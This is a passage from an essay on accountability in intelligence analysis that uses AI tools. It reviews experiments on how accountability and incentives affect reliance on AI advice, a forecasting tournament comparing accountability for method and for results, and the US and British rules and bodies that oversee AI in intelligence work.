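Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots of modern airliners accountable in a similar way, and the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are already responsible for passengers' lives, so a researcher's request to explain a few decisions probably adds little.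 The same may be true of experienced intelligence analysts.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they do not know their audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement.

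Suppose that before the analyst opens the file, a supervisor at the fusion centre says, "I'll ask you what else could explain Weber's behaviour." The analyst would then probably consider the thesis. If the supervisor instead says she is sure that Weber is dangerous, the analyst can most easily satisfy her by agreeing. If she asks for other explanations only after the police have searched the flat, the analyst has a strong reason to defend the report.

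Accountability can increase some of the errors it is supposed to prevent. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's chapter for a National Research Council study of intelligence analysis, lists experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made people stick to failing decisions or give weight to irrelevant details.

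### Answering for the use of AI

Experiments with AI advice have only partly reproduced the students' improvement. In *Check the box!* (2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each post and underrated one. One group read that similar systems had made errors. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This second group reported feeling more responsible, but checked the dashboard no more than a control group did. The group that read about errors checked it more. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of responsibility.

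Requiring a reason for each decision worked better. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students each wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only chose which suggestions to accept took 65 per cent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each choice in writing took 41 per cent. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates, 86 per cent with written justification and 81 per cent without, so the students who wrote justifications had not simply become more suspicious.

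But many of the justifications were superficial, and some students lacked the knowledge to recognise a flaw. An analyst who has to explain in one sentence why two records belong to the same man might write "name and county match". That takes a few seconds, and it would help a reviewer somewhat because it shows that the analyst did not compare birth dates.

People may use AI less effectively when they expect someone to examine how much they rely on it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 people to classify 50 blurred images and showed them an AI recommendation after each first answer. Everyone knew that a short video call would follow, and half also knew that the caller would compare their use of the AI with other people's. This half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often and was 2.7 points less accurate, although both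 groups could earn the same bonus for a correct answer. An agency that audits how often analysts accept the software's matches could therefore unintentionally increase algorithm aversion, and would do better to audit whether they accepted the right ones.

Rewarding accuracy improves people's use of AI, but only somewhat. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people hard questions about visual details in films and offered advice from an AI that was nearly always wrong. In one of their five experiments, with 843 people, participants without AI declined to answer 32 per cent of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 2 per cent. When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, those without AI declined 41 per cent and those with it 8 per cent. With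 these incentives, people with AI asked for its advice less often and got 16 per cent of the answers right instead of 11, but those without AI got 27 per cent right.

These people had only small sums of money at stake and did not answer to a supervisor, and an AI that is always wrong is an extreme case. But the result is worrying for fusion because "we don't know" is often the correct assessment. Feedback may help more than money alone. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which people rejected 42 per cent of faulty AI advice, up from 20 per cent, when they were given a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. Because people received both together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

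In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that incentives that adjusted to the situation reduced overreliance on AI, while fixed ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts, and none made people answer to an employer for an AI's mistake over months or years. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is varying people's accountability for AI errors in a sales forecasting task, but it runs until December 2027.

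### Judging the method or the result

A supervisor can hold an analyst accountable for working properly or for being right. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest comparison of these two kinds of accountability, from a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could change their probabilities until each question closed.

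The researchers gave all the volunteers the same training, then randomly assigned them to three forms of accountability. One group was judged only on accuracy. Another was judged on method, using a score that combined measures of effort, such as how often they updated their forecasts, with other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. For the third group, accuracy and method each counted for half.

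Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, the score is 0.25² for the event happening plus 0.25² for it not happening, or 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts before scoring them.

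| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readers who changed their own forecast after reading a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The difference between the best and worst of these scores is real but modest. It is about the same as the difference between always giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 63 per cent and always giving it 59 per cent. The gap grew during the ten months, as one would expect if people held accountable for results were learning from them. For individual forecasters the gap was small, and it disappeared on one of the two accuracy measures.

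People held accountable for their method wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85 per cent of the time, and the improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Explanations matter in intelligence reports because a detective or commander needs reasons as well as a probability. Judging people on both method and results gave up little accuracy and kept most of the persuasiveness, so it seems the best choice for a fusion centre.

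Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters who were held accountable for their results with forecasters who were not held accountable at all. The second group did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 (lower is better). This is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the researchers, the groups were not well matched, and the group without accountability also received no feedback. It may have done worse because its members never learned when they were wrong.

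Critics of judging people by method could cite the tournament, while defenders could say that counting updates and web links measures good method poorly. The researchers concede that a better set of guidelines might have closed the gap. In their data, forecasters who reported following the guidelines more often were more accurate in all three groups.

American intelligence agencies mostly judge analysts by their methods. Of the eight analytic standards in the 2007 version of Directive 203, only the last concerned accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers give good reasons for this, including that an analyst can be right by luck and that a warning can prevent the event it predicted. They also describe how people manipulate results. Managers at Heinz, the food company, earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, so they timed shipments to make profits rise. Analysts judged only on accuracy could similarly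 improve their scores by adding easy questions.

The main obstacle to judging fusion analysts by results is that nobody collects the results. Volunteers in the tournament learned the outcome of a question about three times a month, while analysts like Weber's seldom learn whether they were right. If an agency hears about errors mainly through scandals, it will judge analysts mainly by the errors that caused scandals.

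### The swing between misses and false alarms

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that American politics blames intelligence agencies for one kind of error and then for the opposite kind. Critics attacked the agencies for missing the signs of the 9/11 attacks, and then for reading too much into the evidence about Iraq's weapons. An agency punished for a miss can protect itself by warning more readily, which produces false alarms. After enough false alarms, it becomes more cautious about warning and misses the next threat. Tetlock and Mellers call this a "beta-shift cycle", because signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, uses beta for the threshold at which someone raises an alarm.

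Suppose an agency examines 100 dangerous cases and 100 harmless ones. The evidence in each set follows a bell curve, and the centres of the two curves are two standard deviations apart. The first three rows of the table show the same analysts using different thresholds. In the last row, the analysts are better at telling the cases apart, so the centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart.

| Agency | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms |
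|---|---|---|---|
| Before any scandal | 84 | 16 | 16 |
| After criticism for a miss | 93 | 7 | 31 |
| After criticism for a false alarm | 69 | 31 | 7 |
| With better analysis | 93 | 7 | 16 |

Criticism moves the agency from one of the first three rows to another, and each time the agency can point to fewer errors of the kind that caused the scandal. Only a move to the fourth row is an improvement that both sets of critics should welcome. Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies give numerical probabilities, score them against events, and use the scores to find out which training and methods work. Policymakers would then decide openly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Tetlock and Mellers admit that few politicians want to be caught accepting any number of missed attacks.

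Their article argues for a theory without testing it, and its curves are hypothetical. Several of the cases fit the theory. After the failed Christmas Day bombing in 2009, the government roughly doubled its no-fly list. The failure to warn of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol is probably the best evidence for the theory, because some DHS intelligence staff attributed their caution to earlier criticism.

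Iraq is a less certain example. Analysts who overestimated its weapons in 2002 remembered 9/11, but also 1991, when inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme far more advanced than the agencies had believed. Sources such as Curveball would have misled them even if nobody had criticised the agencies over 9/11. Iran, the next step in the supposed cycle, also fits badly. In 2007 the agencies judged with high confidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and critics accused them of overcorrecting for Iraq. But in 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency also concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had ended in 2003, although some activities continued for a few years.

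An agency may lower its threshold for warning after an attack because it has learned more about the threat, rather than because it fears blame. If 9/11 showed that al-Qaida could do more harm than anyone had thought, agencies were right to warn about al-Qaida on weaker evidence. Such learning should change their assessments of al-Qaida and similar groups, while fear of blame would make them readier to warn about everything. Telling the two apart would require an agency's rates of misses and false alarms on different subjects before and after a scandal, which no agency has published.

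The threshold is hard to observe in human analysts because nobody records how much evidence a supervisor wants at a given time. In software that scores tips or matches, it is a number that an administrator can change quickly after bad publicity. The software could also record who changed the number, when and why, which would make changes in the threshold easier to detect than before.

### What the rules ask of American agencies

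The value of an accountability rule depends on whether it names a person, whether that person can see the evidence and stop the action, and whether anyone outside the agency learns of an error. The table compares the main American rules and a British law on these points.

| Rule | Names a person? | Can that person see the evidence and stop the action? | Does anyone outside learn of an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
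| Intelligence agencies' AI principles, 2020 | No, each agency assigns responsibility | Depends on the agency | No such duty |
| National security AI framework, 2024 | Each agency must assign roles | Partly, for uses it calls high-impact | Rarely |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020, and weapons directive, 2023 | Commanders and operators of weapons | For weapons, but not for intelligence reports | No general duty |
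| Federal rule on criminal intelligence files | Whoever reviews a file and keeps it | They can delete the file, but not stop a search | Agencies that received it, but not the suspect |
| White House memorandum on AI, 2025 | Whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact use | Agencies must provide human oversight | The public sees a list of uses, not of errors |
| British Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | The minister and the judge who approve a warrant | Yes, before the agency obtains the data | The commissioner, and sometimes the victim |

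The intelligence agencies' principles commit them to identifying who is responsible for AI and its outcomes, but leave the details to each agency. Directives 203 and 206 tell analysts how to describe and cite their sources, but do not specify who must check an AI system's conclusion.

The national security framework, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, is more specific. It forbids agencies to circulate analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warn readers of this. The rule would have applied to the CIA report that Semafor said no human had helped to write. But the word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid. It might not cover the report on the Chinese ship, for example, because an analyst asked the questions and could claim to have contributed. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, so the framework's practical force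 is uncertain.

Under the Pentagon's five AI principles, staff remain responsible for AI, its methods must be traceable, and people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's tests and senior reviews do not apply to a chatbot that identifies a ship's cargo, because it is not a weapon, even though its answer can lead armed people to board the ship.

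The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum requires the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to permit "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. It treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Each of its seven leading projects, one of which develops AI agents for planning and carrying out military operations, has a single accountable leader. This passes the first test better than most rules do, but the leaders answer mainly for meeting deadlines. The experiments suggest that accountability for speed gives people no particular reason to become more accurate.

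Fusion centres have an older and in some ways better rule, Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers shared criminal intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants. An agency may keep a person's name in such a database only on reasonable suspicion of involvement in crime, and may not record political or religious views unless they relate directly to criminal conduct. It must label information by how reliable it is and log who received it and why. Within five years it must either delete the file or have a reviewer justify keeping it, and record the reviewer's name and the date. It must also tell agencies that received the information about any correction.

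That last duty was needed in the Illinois pump case, and a program could carry it out automatically by sending the correction to everyone in the log. But the rule has gaps where fusion is most likely to go wrong. It does not cover ordinary investigation files, or tips and reports of suspicious activity, which centres keep separately under a lower standard. Weber's photographs would first be filed among those tips and reports, and so might an AI system's match between him and the chlorine. The rule, whose main text dates from 1993, also does not specify whether a program's score can support reasonable suspicion. It requires facts that would give a trained officer a basis for suspicion, so a score that no officer can explain should not be enough.

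For most civilian agencies, including DHS and the FBI's law enforcement work, the main rule on AI is a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025. It sets strict conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and have someone formally accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

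On paper, this comes closest to passing all three tests, but agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and the Justice Department missed the deadline. An appeal also helps only people who know that the software was involved. If the police had searched Weber's flat and left without charging him, he would probably never have learned that a program had linked him to the chlorine.

The list of AI uses that DHS publishes under the same policy has other gaps. The requirement exempts the intelligence agencies, including the DHS office that posts analysts at fusion centres, and does not cover software that a state buys for its own fusion centre. The memorandum also exempts national security systems. The entries give no error rates, and in 2024 Congress's auditors found that one of the two cybersecurity uses DHS had listed was not AI.

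### Review from outside

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act covers the collection of private data, such as intercepted calls and large sets of personal records. A minister issues the most intrusive warrants, and a senior judge must approve them before they take effect, except in urgent cases. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, also a senior judge, inspects the agencies and can demand documents. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner on how new technology affects these powers. The commissioner can also examine how an agency uses AI to search the data it has collected.

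The Act also requires agencies to report certain errors to the commissioner, who must tell the person affected if the error was serious, meaning that it caused significant harm, and disclosure is in the public interest. American law has no general equivalent for intelligence errors. Published reports describe police searching innocent people's homes, or arresting them, after someone linked an internet address to the wrong household. These errors closely resemble the confusion of the two Paul Webers.

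However, the duty concerns breaches of the rules on obtaining and handling data. If an agency lawfully obtained Weber's telephone records and a model wrongly classified him as a plotter based on them, the agency might have nothing to report. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a wider remit. It can review any federal activity related to national security and see nearly all the documents, but its recommendations are not binding. It has begun reviewing how the country's security agencies use and govern AI.

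The United States has several bodies that could do similar work, but they were much weaker at the start of 2026 than two years earlier. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, needs three of its five members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. In March 2025 DHS dismissed most of the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had investigated complaints from the public and reviewed fusion centres' work. After a lawsuit, the department said the office would continue its legal duties, with far fewer people.

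Inspectors general can obtain classified documents and interview staff, so they are probably the best placed to investigate a case like the Chinese ship. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons and systems by about half, to 46 people. The cut matters for AI because the office's independent tests are one of the few ways to find errors before anyone is held accountable for them.

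The Government Accountability Office still conducts audits for Congress, including one of FBI assessments in 2026. It can ask an agency for the outcomes of thousands of alerts, which is the evidence needed to judge by results. But it examines programmes rather than individual reports, and it can only recommend changes.
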